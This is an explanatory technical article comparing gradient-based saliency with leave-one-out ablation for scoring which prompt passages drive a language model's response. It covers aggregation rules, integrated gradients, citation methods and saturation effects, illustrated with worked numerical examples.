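# Gradient saliency summed over passages compared with leave-one-out ablation of context

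## Two ways to score a passage in a prompt

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to its response. The prompt may contain ten search results, a contract or a long conversation, and an attribution method gives each part a numerical score. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues coined the term and used these scores to check whether a statement is accurate, cut a long context down to what is needed to answer the question, and detect text that an attacker has planted to steer the response.

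Leave-one-out ablation scores a passage by deleting it and measuring how much less probable the response becomes. Gradient saliency leaves the prompt unchanged, computes how sensitive the response's probability is to each word, and adds up those sensitivities over the passage. A passage here means any contiguous part of the context that receives one score, whether a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Many papers call it a source.

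### From tokens to one log-probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, based on the text so far. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which a model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the text "so long and thanks for". To write a response, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and computes new probabilities from the longer text.

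The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Products of many numbers below one soon become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, and the product turns into a sum. Write R for the response, with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, Q for the question and C for the context:

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid Q, C, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

A response that is certain has log-probability 0, and any other response has a negative log-probability. A fall of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

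Suppose a prompt contains three passages. Passage A is "The budget meeting has moved to Thursday." Passage B is "Reminder: the budget meeting is on Thursday." Passage C is "The third-floor printer is out of toner." The question asks for the day of the budget meeting, and the model responds "Thursday." The response has two tokens, the word and the full stop, with probabilities 0.96 and 0.99 (all numbers in this example are invented). Their logarithms, −0.041 and −0.010, add up to a log-probability of −0.051 for the response, or a probability of about 0.95.

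Both methods explain this number and keep the response fixed while the prompt changes. If the model wrote a new response after each change, there would be no single quantity to compare.

### Deleting a passage

The first method removes a passage, leaves the question and the response as they were, and computes the log-probability again. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of passage sᵢ as

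$$D_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

This is the passage's deletion effect, or in most papers its leave-one-out (LOO) score. A positive value means that the response became less probable without the passage, and a negative value means that the passage had been holding the response back. For the meeting example:

| Prompt contains | Probability of "Thursday." | Log-probability | Fall from the full prompt |
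|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 | −0.051 | |
| B and C (A deleted) | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.054 |
| A and C (B deleted) | 0.92 | −0.083 | 0.032 |
| A and B (C deleted) | 0.96 | −0.041 | −0.010 |
| C only (A and B deleted) | 0.20 | −1.609 | 1.558 |

The last row removes two passages at once, so it is not a leave-one-out score. It shows the effect of removing the prompt's information about Thursday, which leaves the model to guess among five working days. Neither A's nor B's own deletion score reflects this effect, because deleting one leaves the information in the other.

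The cutoff for counting a deletion effect is a matter of convention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of the generated statement by a factor of at least two, which is a deletion effect of 0.69 or more in either direction. By that rule, neither A nor B is relevant to "Thursday." Few sentences in real contexts meet this cutoff. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries paired with Wikipedia articles that averaged 103 sentences each, at most 6 sentences were relevant for 95% of the statements that the model Llama-3-8B generated. On news summaries, the figure was 11.

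The formula varies slightly between papers. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which scores the steps in an AI agent's history, divides the difference by the number of tokens in the response. This stops long responses from getting larger scores merely for being long, and it doesn't change the ranking of passages for any one response. One can also score a single sentence of the response by adding the model's earlier output to the prompt and summing over only that sentence's tokens.

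Leave-one-out ablation takes a lot of computation. Scoring n passages requires n + 1 forward passes (single runs of the network over the prompt and response), one with the full context and one with each passage deleted. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, another question-answering set in the *ContextCite* experiments, averaged 166 sentences. The longest had 872, so scoring each of its sentences for a single response takes 873 forward passes.

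### Causing a response and supporting it

A deletion effect measures a passage's causal effect on the response. It doesn't measure whether the passage supports what the response asserts, although people call both "attribution". Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

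Corroborative attribution compares the content of a response with the content of a passage. It may test whether the response matches the passage's wording exactly, validly paraphrases it, or follows logically from it (entailment). The comparison does not depend on the model that produced the response, so the same passages would corroborate the same response from a different model.

Contributive attribution measures how much a text mattered to a particular model by comparing it with a case where the text was missing. Worledge and colleagues focused mainly on training data, so their comparison was with a model trained without the document. In an appendix, they extend the idea to prompts, where the comparison is with what the model would have produced without the text.

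In the meeting example, A and B corroborate "Thursday" equally well, as anyone can confirm by reading them. But their contributions depend on the model and the rest of the prompt.

The two kinds of attribution often pick the same passage, but each can find one that the other misses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. Because nothing in the context supports the statement, a corroborative method may return nothing, but a contributive method should find the passage that the model misread. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and a retrieved document gives it as Berlin. The model could have produced "Berlin" from training alone and then cited the document because it agreed. In the paper's terms, such a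 citation is correct but not faithful, because the document had no causal effect on the answer. Up to 57% of the citations in the paper's experiment were of this kind.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found much lower rates with a different test. They took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have drawn on its training. Across six open models, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rate depends on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was within five years of the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the finding about citations is firmer. In the four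 larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims drawn from training still carried a citation, and an automatic entailment checker did no better than chance at telling them from claims drawn from the passages.

A supporting passage can therefore have a deletion effect close to zero. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a programming library's documentation snippet that correctly states what the model had already learned in training. They count the low score as a failure of the method, which is one of several objections to using deletion as a standard.

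Worledge and colleagues draw a further distinction within contributive attribution, between a change in the probability of the original output and a change in what the model would have output instead. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a text led the model to write "3,475,000 meters", the meaning would be the same, so the text would not count as a contributor in the second sense. It would count if the model wrote "At least 3,000 kilometers". The deletion effect measures the first kind of change, so it can be nonzero even when the answer stays the same. Without passage A, "Thursday." still has a probability of 0.90, and the model would almost certainly give the same answer.

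### Nudging every token at once

The gradient method also tries to measure what caused the output, but without removing anything from the prompt. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university course notes, explains that neural networks operate on vectors of real numbers, so the system first maps each token to a vector called its embedding. The gradient method relies on this because a vector can lie a hundredth of the way from "Thursday" to "Friday", where there is no word, and the network can still compute a log-probability from it as it would from a real token's embedding.

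The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. Let L stand for the log-probability of the fixed response, and let xⱼ be the embedding of the prompt's j-th token. The gradient at that token, gⱼ, is a vector with one rate for each coordinate of xⱼ. If one of those rates is 0.3, raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises L by about 0.003. For small changes δⱼ to all the tokens together,

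$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_j g_j \cdot \delta_j$$

and the approximation improves as the changes shrink.

Getting all these rates takes little computation, because a single backward pass after the forward pass collects them. It works from the output back to the inputs, using the stored intermediate values. One such pass gives the full gradient of a single-number output however many inputs there are, as the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), this usually takes four or five times as much computation as the output alone, plus extra memory. For the article of 872 sentences, one forward and one backward pass replace 873 forward passes.

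### A small change and a large one

A gradient describes how the model's output changes when the prompt changes very slightly. Deleting a passage is a large change, so when does the gradient predict its effect?

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, put both on one scale. They give each part of the context a weight that runs from 0, fully kept, to 1, deleted, with partial suppression in between. Turned the other way round, this becomes a presence weight t, which is 1 when a passage is fully present and 0 when it is absent. Let Lᵢ(t) be the response's log-probability when passage i has weight t and every other passage is untouched. If a weight of 0 has the same effect as taking the text out, the deletion effect is the whole difference between the two ends,

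$$D_i = L_i(1) - L_i(0)$$

while the gradient supplies only the slope at the end where the passage is present, Lᵢ′(1). If the log-probability changed along a straight line as the passage faded, the two numbers would be equal. Once the line bends, they can differ by any amount.

In the meeting example, once B is removed, only A gives the day. Deleting A then lowers the log-probability from −0.083 to −1.609, a fall of 1.526. Suppose that fading A by one percent lowers it by 0.002. Multiplying by a hundred predicts a fall of 0.2, about 13% of the actual fall. Liaw and colleagues warn that methods based on a local linear approximation can underestimate deletion effects. If the curve were steep near full presence and flat further down, the predicted fall would be too large instead.

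The slope works well enough in easy cases. Liaw and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, twelve short news items and asked what color a certain ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item mentioned the coating. They generated the response once, kept it fixed and summed its tokens' log-probabilities. The seventh item had the steepest slope, and deleting it lowered this sum the most. But no other item repeated the fact, as B repeats A, and the experiment was a proof of concept on a single prompt.

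Researchers have not settled on what it means for a passage to be partly present. Liaw and colleagues scale down the network's attention to the passage's tokens, which gives one slope per passage. Most gradient methods instead differentiate with respect to the embeddings. This gives a vector for every token, often of several thousand numbers, and the user must then choose how to reduce these vectors to a single score for the passage.

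## How token gradients become a passage score

To score a passage, the user reduces each token's gradient vector to a single number, the token's saliency, and then combines the saliencies of all the tokens in the passage. The method chosen for either step can reverse the ranking of two passages.

### Norms and dot products

One way to reduce a vector is to measure its size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares:

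$$\|g_j\|_1 = \sum_k |g_{jk}| \qquad\qquad \|g_j\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{jk}^2}$$

A gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has an L1 norm of 0.7 and an L2 norm of 0.5. Both formulas also work on a whole passage if its tokens' gradients are stacked into a matrix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the L1 norm of all the entries as a baseline for *ContextCite*. Liu and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 formula applied to a matrix. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) uses the L2 norm of gradients to compare the influence of worked examples at different places in a prompt.

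If a token's embedding moves a small distance ε, the log-probability changes by at most about ε times the L2 norm of the gradient, and it changes that much only if the embedding moves along the gradient. Removing a token moves its embedding in one particular direction, but the norm does not depend on that direction.

Gradient times input brings in the embedding itself, by taking its dot product with the gradient:

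$$s_j = g_j \cdot x_j = \sum_k g_{jk}\, x_{jk}$$

For the same gradient (0.3, −0.4), the score is 0.7 if the token's embedding is (1, −1), −0.7 if it is (−1, 1), and 0 if it is (4, 3). The gradient norm is the same in all three cases.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues explained in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that this product estimates how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, meaning it extrapolates in a straight line from the slope. On images and DNA sequences, they found the product better than the bare gradient but worse than their own method, DeepLIFT.

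Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) had applied the same dot product to text two years earlier, in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They represented each word as a vector with a 1 at that word's dictionary entry and 0 everywhere else. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at that embedding. Their network also built a single vector for each sentence, so the same formula scored sentences directly. They used these scores to select at most a fifth of the sentences in each film review. A classifier trained on full reviews judged whether a review was positive with 82.8% accuracy from these extracts, compared with 83.0% from the full text and 73.2% from randomly chosen sentences.

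A language model has no single input vector for a sentence, so its score has to come from the tokens.

### Fading a whole passage

Let S be the set of token positions in a passage. Multiply every embedding in S by a presence weight t and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Write L_S(t) for the response's log-probability at weight t, and gⱼ(t) for the gradient at token j when the passage has that weight. As t changes, each embedding t·xⱼ moves at the rate xⱼ, so the chain rule gives

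$$L_S'(t) = \sum_{j \in S} g_j(t) \cdot x_j$$

At t = 1 the prompt is the real one, and the gradients are those from the ordinary backward pass:

$$L_S'(1) = \sum_{j \in S} g_j \cdot x_j$$

The right-hand side is the signed sum of gradient times input over the passage's tokens. It equals the slope of the log-probability at full presence. Following that slope in a straight line down to t = 0 gives a prediction:

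$$L_S(1) - L_S(0) \approx \sum_{j \in S} g_j \cdot x_j$$

The signed sum therefore estimates how far the response's log-probability would fall if the passage's embeddings were scaled down to zero. If passage A in the meeting example were faded this way, the predicted fall of 0.2 would be the sum of its tokens' gradient-times-input scores.

This prediction can differ from the deletion effect because the curve bends, but also because setting embeddings to zero may not have the same effect as deleting the tokens. Zeroed tokens keep their places in the prompt, whereas deletion closes the gap.

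A gradient norm makes no such prediction. It is never negative, so it cannot show that a passage makes the response less likely, as passage C did slightly in the meeting example. Its units also differ, because it measures change in log-probability per unit of distance in embedding space and does not include how far the embedding will move. It can only provide a limit, since the size of gⱼ · xⱼ cannot exceed the L2 norm of the gradient multiplied by the L2 norm of the embedding.

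### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients (IG) as a remedy for relying on the slope at a single point. The user picks a reference input x′ to stand for "absent", which most papers call the baseline. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs:

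$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} L\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended all-zero embeddings as the reference input for integrated gradients (IG), but other choices can change the scores. The integral is approximated by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so IG takes far more computation than gradient times input and can take as much as deleting every passage in turn.

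In return, the scores have a property called completeness. Over the whole input, they add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the reference input:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = L(x) - L(x')$$

The quantity inside the integral, summed over all tokens, is the derivative of L along the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores therefore add up to the difference in L between the two ends of the path. If the computed scores do not add up to roughly that difference, the approximation of the integral needs more points.

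Completeness fixes the total, but not each passage's share. Suppose the reference input for the meeting prompt blanks out only A and B, and this has the same effect as deleting both. The log-probability then falls from −0.051 to −1.609, so the IG scores of A and B must add up to 1.558. Their individual deletion effects, 0.054 and 0.032, add up to only 0.086.

The totals differ because IG fades A and B together, while leave-one-out removes one and keeps the other. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, made the comparison exact by writing the effect of setting a single input to zero as an average gradient too. Applied to a passage, their formula is

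$$L_S(1) - L_S(0) = \sum_{j \in S} x_j \cdot \int_0^1 g_j(t)\, dt$$

This is an equality, with no approximation. With zero embeddings standing for absence, all three signed scores multiply the same embeddings by gradients, and differ only in where they take those gradients:

| Score for a passage | Where the gradient comes from | What fades |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | The real prompt | Nothing |
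| Integrated gradients | The average along a path | The whole prompt together |
| Effect of zeroing the passage | The average along a path | That passage alone |

### When the signed scores agree

If the gradient is the same everywhere, it makes no difference where one takes it. That is the case for a linear function,

$$L(x) = b + \sum_j w_j \cdot x_j$$

whose gradient at token j is always wⱼ. Gradient times input gives the passage a score of Σ wⱼ · xⱼ over its tokens. Averaging a constant gradient leaves it unchanged, so IG gives the same number. Setting the passage's embeddings to zero removes exactly those terms from the sum, so the log-probability falls by the same amount again.

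Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence and also a converse. For all the methods they compared, the scores of the inputs in a set add up to the effect of removing the whole set, for sets of every size, only if the model behaves linearly. One of their networks, a very shallow classifier of film reviews, was close to linear. Each word contributed almost independently of the words around it, and all the methods gave equivalent results. The meeting example is far from linear, since the effect of deleting A depends heavily on whether B is present.

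Even in a linear model, the gradient alone can disagree with the signed scores. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look far more important. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. The gradient measures the effect of investing one more dollar, while gradient times input measures how much each investment contributed to the total. Deleting a passage also measures contribution.

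### Finding planted words

Gradient norms have often been better than gradient times input at finding the tokens that matter, although by this reasoning they should be worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found the norm more effective for passages.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues provide some of the early evidence. In their example, a classifier judged the sentiment of a film review, and the word "eastwood" got the highest score of any token by the L2 norm but the lowest by gradient times input. Nobody can tell from the review alone which score is right, so they built test cases with a known answer.

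One study tested saliency methods by inserting invented tokens into copies of a dataset's examples and labeling the copies by a rule based on those tokens. In the simplest rule, a single token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second special token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The copies made the training data 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged data scored close to 100% on test examples labeled by the rule, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The models trained on the enlarged data must therefore have been using the planted tokens. The study scored each saliency method by its precision, which for a text with k planted tokens is the fraction of the k highest-ranked tokens that were planted.

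The study used three rules with each of three datasets. On BERT, an early transformer, the L2 norm had an average precision of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for gradient times input. On an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, gradient times input did better, with 0.82 compared with 0.61 for the L2 norm. Using the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm made almost no difference on BERT. Taking the plain mean of the gradient's coordinates there gave a precision below 0.5 in every case, because positive and negative coordinates cancel.

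Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy. The sign of the scores may also matter. When the order of two tokens decides the label, one of them may on its own favor the wrong label, and a signed ranking could put it near the bottom. But the sign can't be the whole explanation, because gradient times input also did poorly on BERT with only one planted token, with precisions between 0.29 and 0.59.

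These results are about finding tokens, which does not require predicting the size or direction of an effect. They also come from one training run of each model, and the models are classifiers much smaller than current language models. The BERT result is a good reason to try a norm when searching for influential tokens, but the norm is still not an estimate of the deletion effect.

Signs do carry usable information in newer models. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that lead a model toward or away from a preferred answer. They applied IG to the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of a rejected one, then summed the coordinates of each token's result with their signs. A norm would have ranked the most positive and most negative tokens together at the top. In prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing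 the most negative tokens strengthened the preference for the better answer in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and removing the most positive ones weakened it.

### Adding up the tokens

Once every token has a score, the user still has to combine them. Suppose a short passage has four tokens with scores of +0.6, +0.5, −0.1 and 0. A long passage has forty tokens, with scores that alternate between +0.05 and −0.05. The common rules give these results:

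| Rule | 4-token passage | 40-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Signed mean | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Tokens in the top 5% of all 44 | 2 | 0 |

The sum of absolute values is the only rule that ranks the long passage first. Every token adds to the sum, whatever its sign, so forty negligible tokens outweigh two strong ones, an effect called length bias. If all tokens have equally large gradients, doubling a passage's length doubles its L1 norm but raises its Frobenius norm by only about 41%, because the Frobenius norm grows with the square root of the length. The bias does little harm when all passages are sentences of similar length. But when a prompt combines a one-line note with a ten-page contract, the contract can rank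 first merely because it is long.

In the signed sum, positive and negative scores cancel. The long passage's score of 0 may be right, since it predicts that fading the whole passage would leave the log-probability unchanged to first order. But a passage with one token at +0.8 and another at −0.8 also scores 0, even though it would matter to someone looking for the text the model relied on. Length can also affect the signed sum. If the forty small scores were noise with random signs instead of alternating ones, their sum would typically be about 0.3 away from zero, and that distance would grow with the square root of the length. Long irrelevant passages can therefore land near the top or bottom of a ranking by chance.

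Dividing the sum by the number of tokens stops the score from growing with passage length, but it dilutes passages that contain a single decisive phrase. Adding 36 tokens with scores of 0 to the short passage lowers its mean from 0.25 to 0.025, while its signed sum stays at 1.0, as it should if the added words have no effect. The mean measures how concentrated the saliency is, whereas deletion measures the effect of the whole passage. The maximum avoids dilution but ignores every token except the strongest. If the model splits a date into three tokens that score 0.3 each, a passage with one token at 0.4 would rank above the passage containing the date.

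Researchers have not settled on one rule for combining token scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores one sentence's influence on another by averaging over all pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) scores a word by adding up the scores of its pieces.

The case for a sum is stronger when the goal is to approximate deletion effects. The signed sum of gradient times input is the only entry in the table that follows from the fading argument, and deletion effects can be nearly additive. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's deletion effect and the sum of its sentences' deletion effects. When token scores are summed, a paragraph's score always equals the total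 of its sentences' scores, which is not true of means or maxima.

### From salient tokens to cited documents

Some applications need a list of documents to cite rather than a score. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) built MIRAGE for this purpose in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It uses a threshold instead of a sum and combines gradients with a form of ablation.

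MIRAGE first finds the answer tokens that depend on the retrieved documents. For each answer token, it computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents, then measures how much the two distributions differ using KL divergence. The version that needs no human-labeled examples keeps the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

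For each token it keeps, the method then finds the token the model would have written at that point without the documents. Suppose the model wrote "Thursday" and would otherwise have written "Monday". MIRAGE computes the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities, p("Thursday") − p("Monday"), and takes the gradient's L2 norm at every document token. Words that only make a weekday more likely tend to raise both probabilities, so their effects partly cancel in the difference, while the effects of words that favor Thursday over Monday remain.

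Finally, MIRAGE keeps the document tokens with the largest norms, either the top three or the top 5%, and looks up which documents they belong to. A sentence's citations are all the documents found this way for any of its tokens.

Because the method doesn't sum scores over a document, many weak tokens cannot add up to a citation. Longer documents are still somewhat more likely to be cited, since they have more tokens that could fall in the top 5%. When several documents contain the same information, their deletion scores fall, but Qi and colleagues warn that MIRAGE can give redundant citations. In the meeting example, it might well cite both A and B, although deleting either one hardly changes the probability of the answer.

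Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on short answers in five languages, for which people had marked whether each document supported the answer. With the top-5% threshold and no labeled examples, MIRAGE matched those human labels 83.4% of the time. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters matched them 84.2% of the time with machine translations and 68.0% without. Any threshold between 3% and 20% gave MIRAGE similar agreement. On longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with asking the model to cite its own sources, using the entailment model to judge the citations. Switching from self-citation to MIRAGE raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr. For Llama 2, F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2.

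Both tests favor documents that support the sentence, while the gradient is meant to measure how much a document contributed to it. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, but the retrieved document explained how to stop an alarm that had already gone off. The entailment model and the model's own citation both linked the sentence to this document. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document does not support the sentence. But if the model misread the document, the document did contribute. The gradient probably played no part in this outcome, because some tokens are always in the top 5%. MIRAGE most likely cited nothing because its first step found no token in the sentence that depended on the documents. Deleting the document and scoring the sentence again would show whether the model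 had drawn on it.

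## Why a decisive passage can have a small gradient

Sundararajan and colleagues showed what gradients miss with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, but moving x back to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0.

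This is called saturation. The output barely responds to small changes in an input, although removing that input would change the output greatly. Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero score as a failure. They require a nonzero score for a feature whenever the real input and the reference input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. IG meets this requirement because its path also crosses the sloping part of the function. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, warn that a language model's log-probability can also have a zero derivative where a larger change would matter, so they add second derivatives to their score. At x = 2, however, the second derivative of f is also 0.

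Language models have flat regions like this at the output, inside attention and around their normalization layers.

### Near-certain answers

The log-odds of a token with probability p is z = log(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 when p is one half, and it keeps growing as p approaches 1. The log-probability does not, because it can never exceed 0. Its slope with respect to the log-odds is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

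Suppose a passage adds 10 to the log-odds of a one-token response, and that fading the passage removes this contribution in proportion. The gradient then estimates the fall in log-probability as 10 × (1 − p), with p taken from the full prompt. The estimate depends on what the log-odds would have been without the passage:

| Log-odds without the passage | Log-odds with it | p with it | Gradient estimate | Deletion effect |
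|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0034 | 2.13 |
| −12 | −2 | 0.12 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The passage contributes the same amount in both rows, but the gradient estimate is about 11% too low when the passage leaves the model unsure and too low by a factor of more than 600 when it makes the answer nearly certain. In the second case, fading the passage halfway lowers the log-probability by less than 0.05, and the last fifth of the fade accounts for 1.43 of the total drop of 2.13.

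*GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits the error of such a straight-line estimate to half the largest curvature along the path, multiplied by the square of the distance. Here the curvature is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, and the distance is 10, so the error could be as large as 12.5. This limit is too loose to show that the estimate is accurate for an effect of 2.13.

The factor 1 − p is not peculiar to this example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, prove that for any token in a vocabulary of any size,

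$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\, \nabla \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

They also derive bounds for the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The L2 norm of the log-odds gradient is always between 1 and √2. The norm of the log-probability gradient is at most √2(1 − p), or about 0.0005 in the first row of the table.

The obvious fix is to take the gradient of the log-odds instead. In both rows, the gradient estimate and the deletion effect on the log-odds are then exactly 10. They match because the example assumes that the passage's contribution fades linearly. Using the log-odds removes the nonlinearity at the output, but not any nonlinearities earlier in the network.

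Shi and colleagues avoid the same problem in a classifier that combines images, text and other data. They differentiate the predicted class's logit because the usual loss, the negative log-probability, can give weak gradients when the classifier is confident. For a language model, log-odds is a safer target than the logit because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A passage that did only this would get credit under a logit target but none under log-odds.

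Differentiating the probability is worse than differentiating the log-probability. As *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains, softmax multiplies the gradient of the target's logit by p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 1. This factor also vanishes near 0, where the log-probability still has a usable gradient. MIRAGE, the citation method described earlier, differentiates a difference between two probabilities, so its gradients shrink too. This does little harm because MIRAGE only ranks document tokens for one answer token at a time.

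### One response token or several

For a single response token, the same factor, 1 − p, multiplies every gradient in the prompt. Norms, dot products and their sums all shrink by that factor, so the ranking of passages stays the same. If the passages' contributions to the log-odds are additive, deletion gives that ranking too, because removing a larger contribution always lowers the log-probability more.

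Only the absolute size of the scores is misleading. When p is 0.9997, a passage would have to add more than 2,000 to the log-odds for its gradient score to reach 0.69, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' cutoff for relevance.

A response of several tokens has a different factor for each one:

$$\nabla L = \sum_t (1 - p_t)\, \nabla \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

The gradient therefore gives most weight to the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. In the meeting example, "Thursday" had a probability of 0.96 and the full stop 0.99, so the factors are 0.04 and 0.01, and the word that matters gets four times the weight of the punctuation. Often the word that matters gets less weight than the words around it, because a model may assign a probability near 1 to a date it has just read but spread probability over several ways of introducing it.

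Take a new prompt and a response of two tokens. Passage A adds 10 to the log-odds of a date, which ends up with a probability of 0.9997. Passage C adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a word of phrasing, which ends up at 0.4. Neither passage affects the other token. The scores depend on which quantity one explains:

| Quantity explained | A, gradient | A, deletion | C, gradient | C, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
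| Log-probability of the response | 0.003 | 2.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds of the whole response | 0.006 | 2.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the tokens' log-odds | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the log-probability as the target, the gradient ranks C far above A, while deletion puts A well ahead. Converting the probability of the whole response to log-odds doesn't help, because it divides both gradient scores by the same number, one minus the probability of the response, and leaves the imbalance between the tokens unchanged. Correcting that imbalance requires converting each token's probability to log-odds before summing.

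Token-by-token log-odds have the drawback of magnifying tiny changes in the probability of near-certain tokens. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of a full stop from 0.999999 to 0.9999, its log-odds fall by 4.6, but its log-probability falls by only 0.0001. Summed over a long response, many such changes could outweigh a real one. A gradient of the log-odds also doesn't estimate the deletion effect as defined in log-probability, so a comparison of the two methods should use the same target for both.

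### Confident tokens in training data and reasoning

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of target can matter, although neither scores passages in a prompt.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They then traced the model's answers to its training documents using attribution methods that compare the gradient of an answer with the gradient of each document, both taken with respect to the model's weights. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, each scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Tokens stating a fact the model has learned well therefore contribute little.

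Switching the document tokens to log-odds moved one relevant document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. In one set of tests, the switch raised the share of relevant documents found from 1% to 35%. The share reached 100% when Yu and colleagues also averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. On an existing benchmark, they then removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. The model's factual accuracy fell more with log-odds for all three methods they tested, and for one of them the drop grew from 8% to 40%.

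Every question in the study had a one-token answer. The model's confidence in that token could not affect the ranking, so the gains came from the documents' side of the comparison. A passage score for a long response also sums over tokens with unequal confidence, but those tokens are in the response. It is reasonable to expect a gain there too, but this experiment did not measure it.

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) measured how probable a model's answer is after it writes out its reasoning. Four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters solved grade-school math problems. The reasoning typically stated the answer before the final answer began, so the answer's tokens had negative log-probabilities of only 0.00009 to 0.0036. At values this small, 1 − p nearly equals the negative log-probability. Removing the reasoning raised the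 negative log-probability by 1.24 to 1.65.

Mishra studied which attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, can be removed without harming a model. The study scored each head by replacing its output with an average and measuring the increase in loss. The two smaller models were 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points less accurate after removing the heads that mattered least for the answer tokens than after removing those that mattered least for the reasoning tokens. The results for the two larger models were inconclusive.

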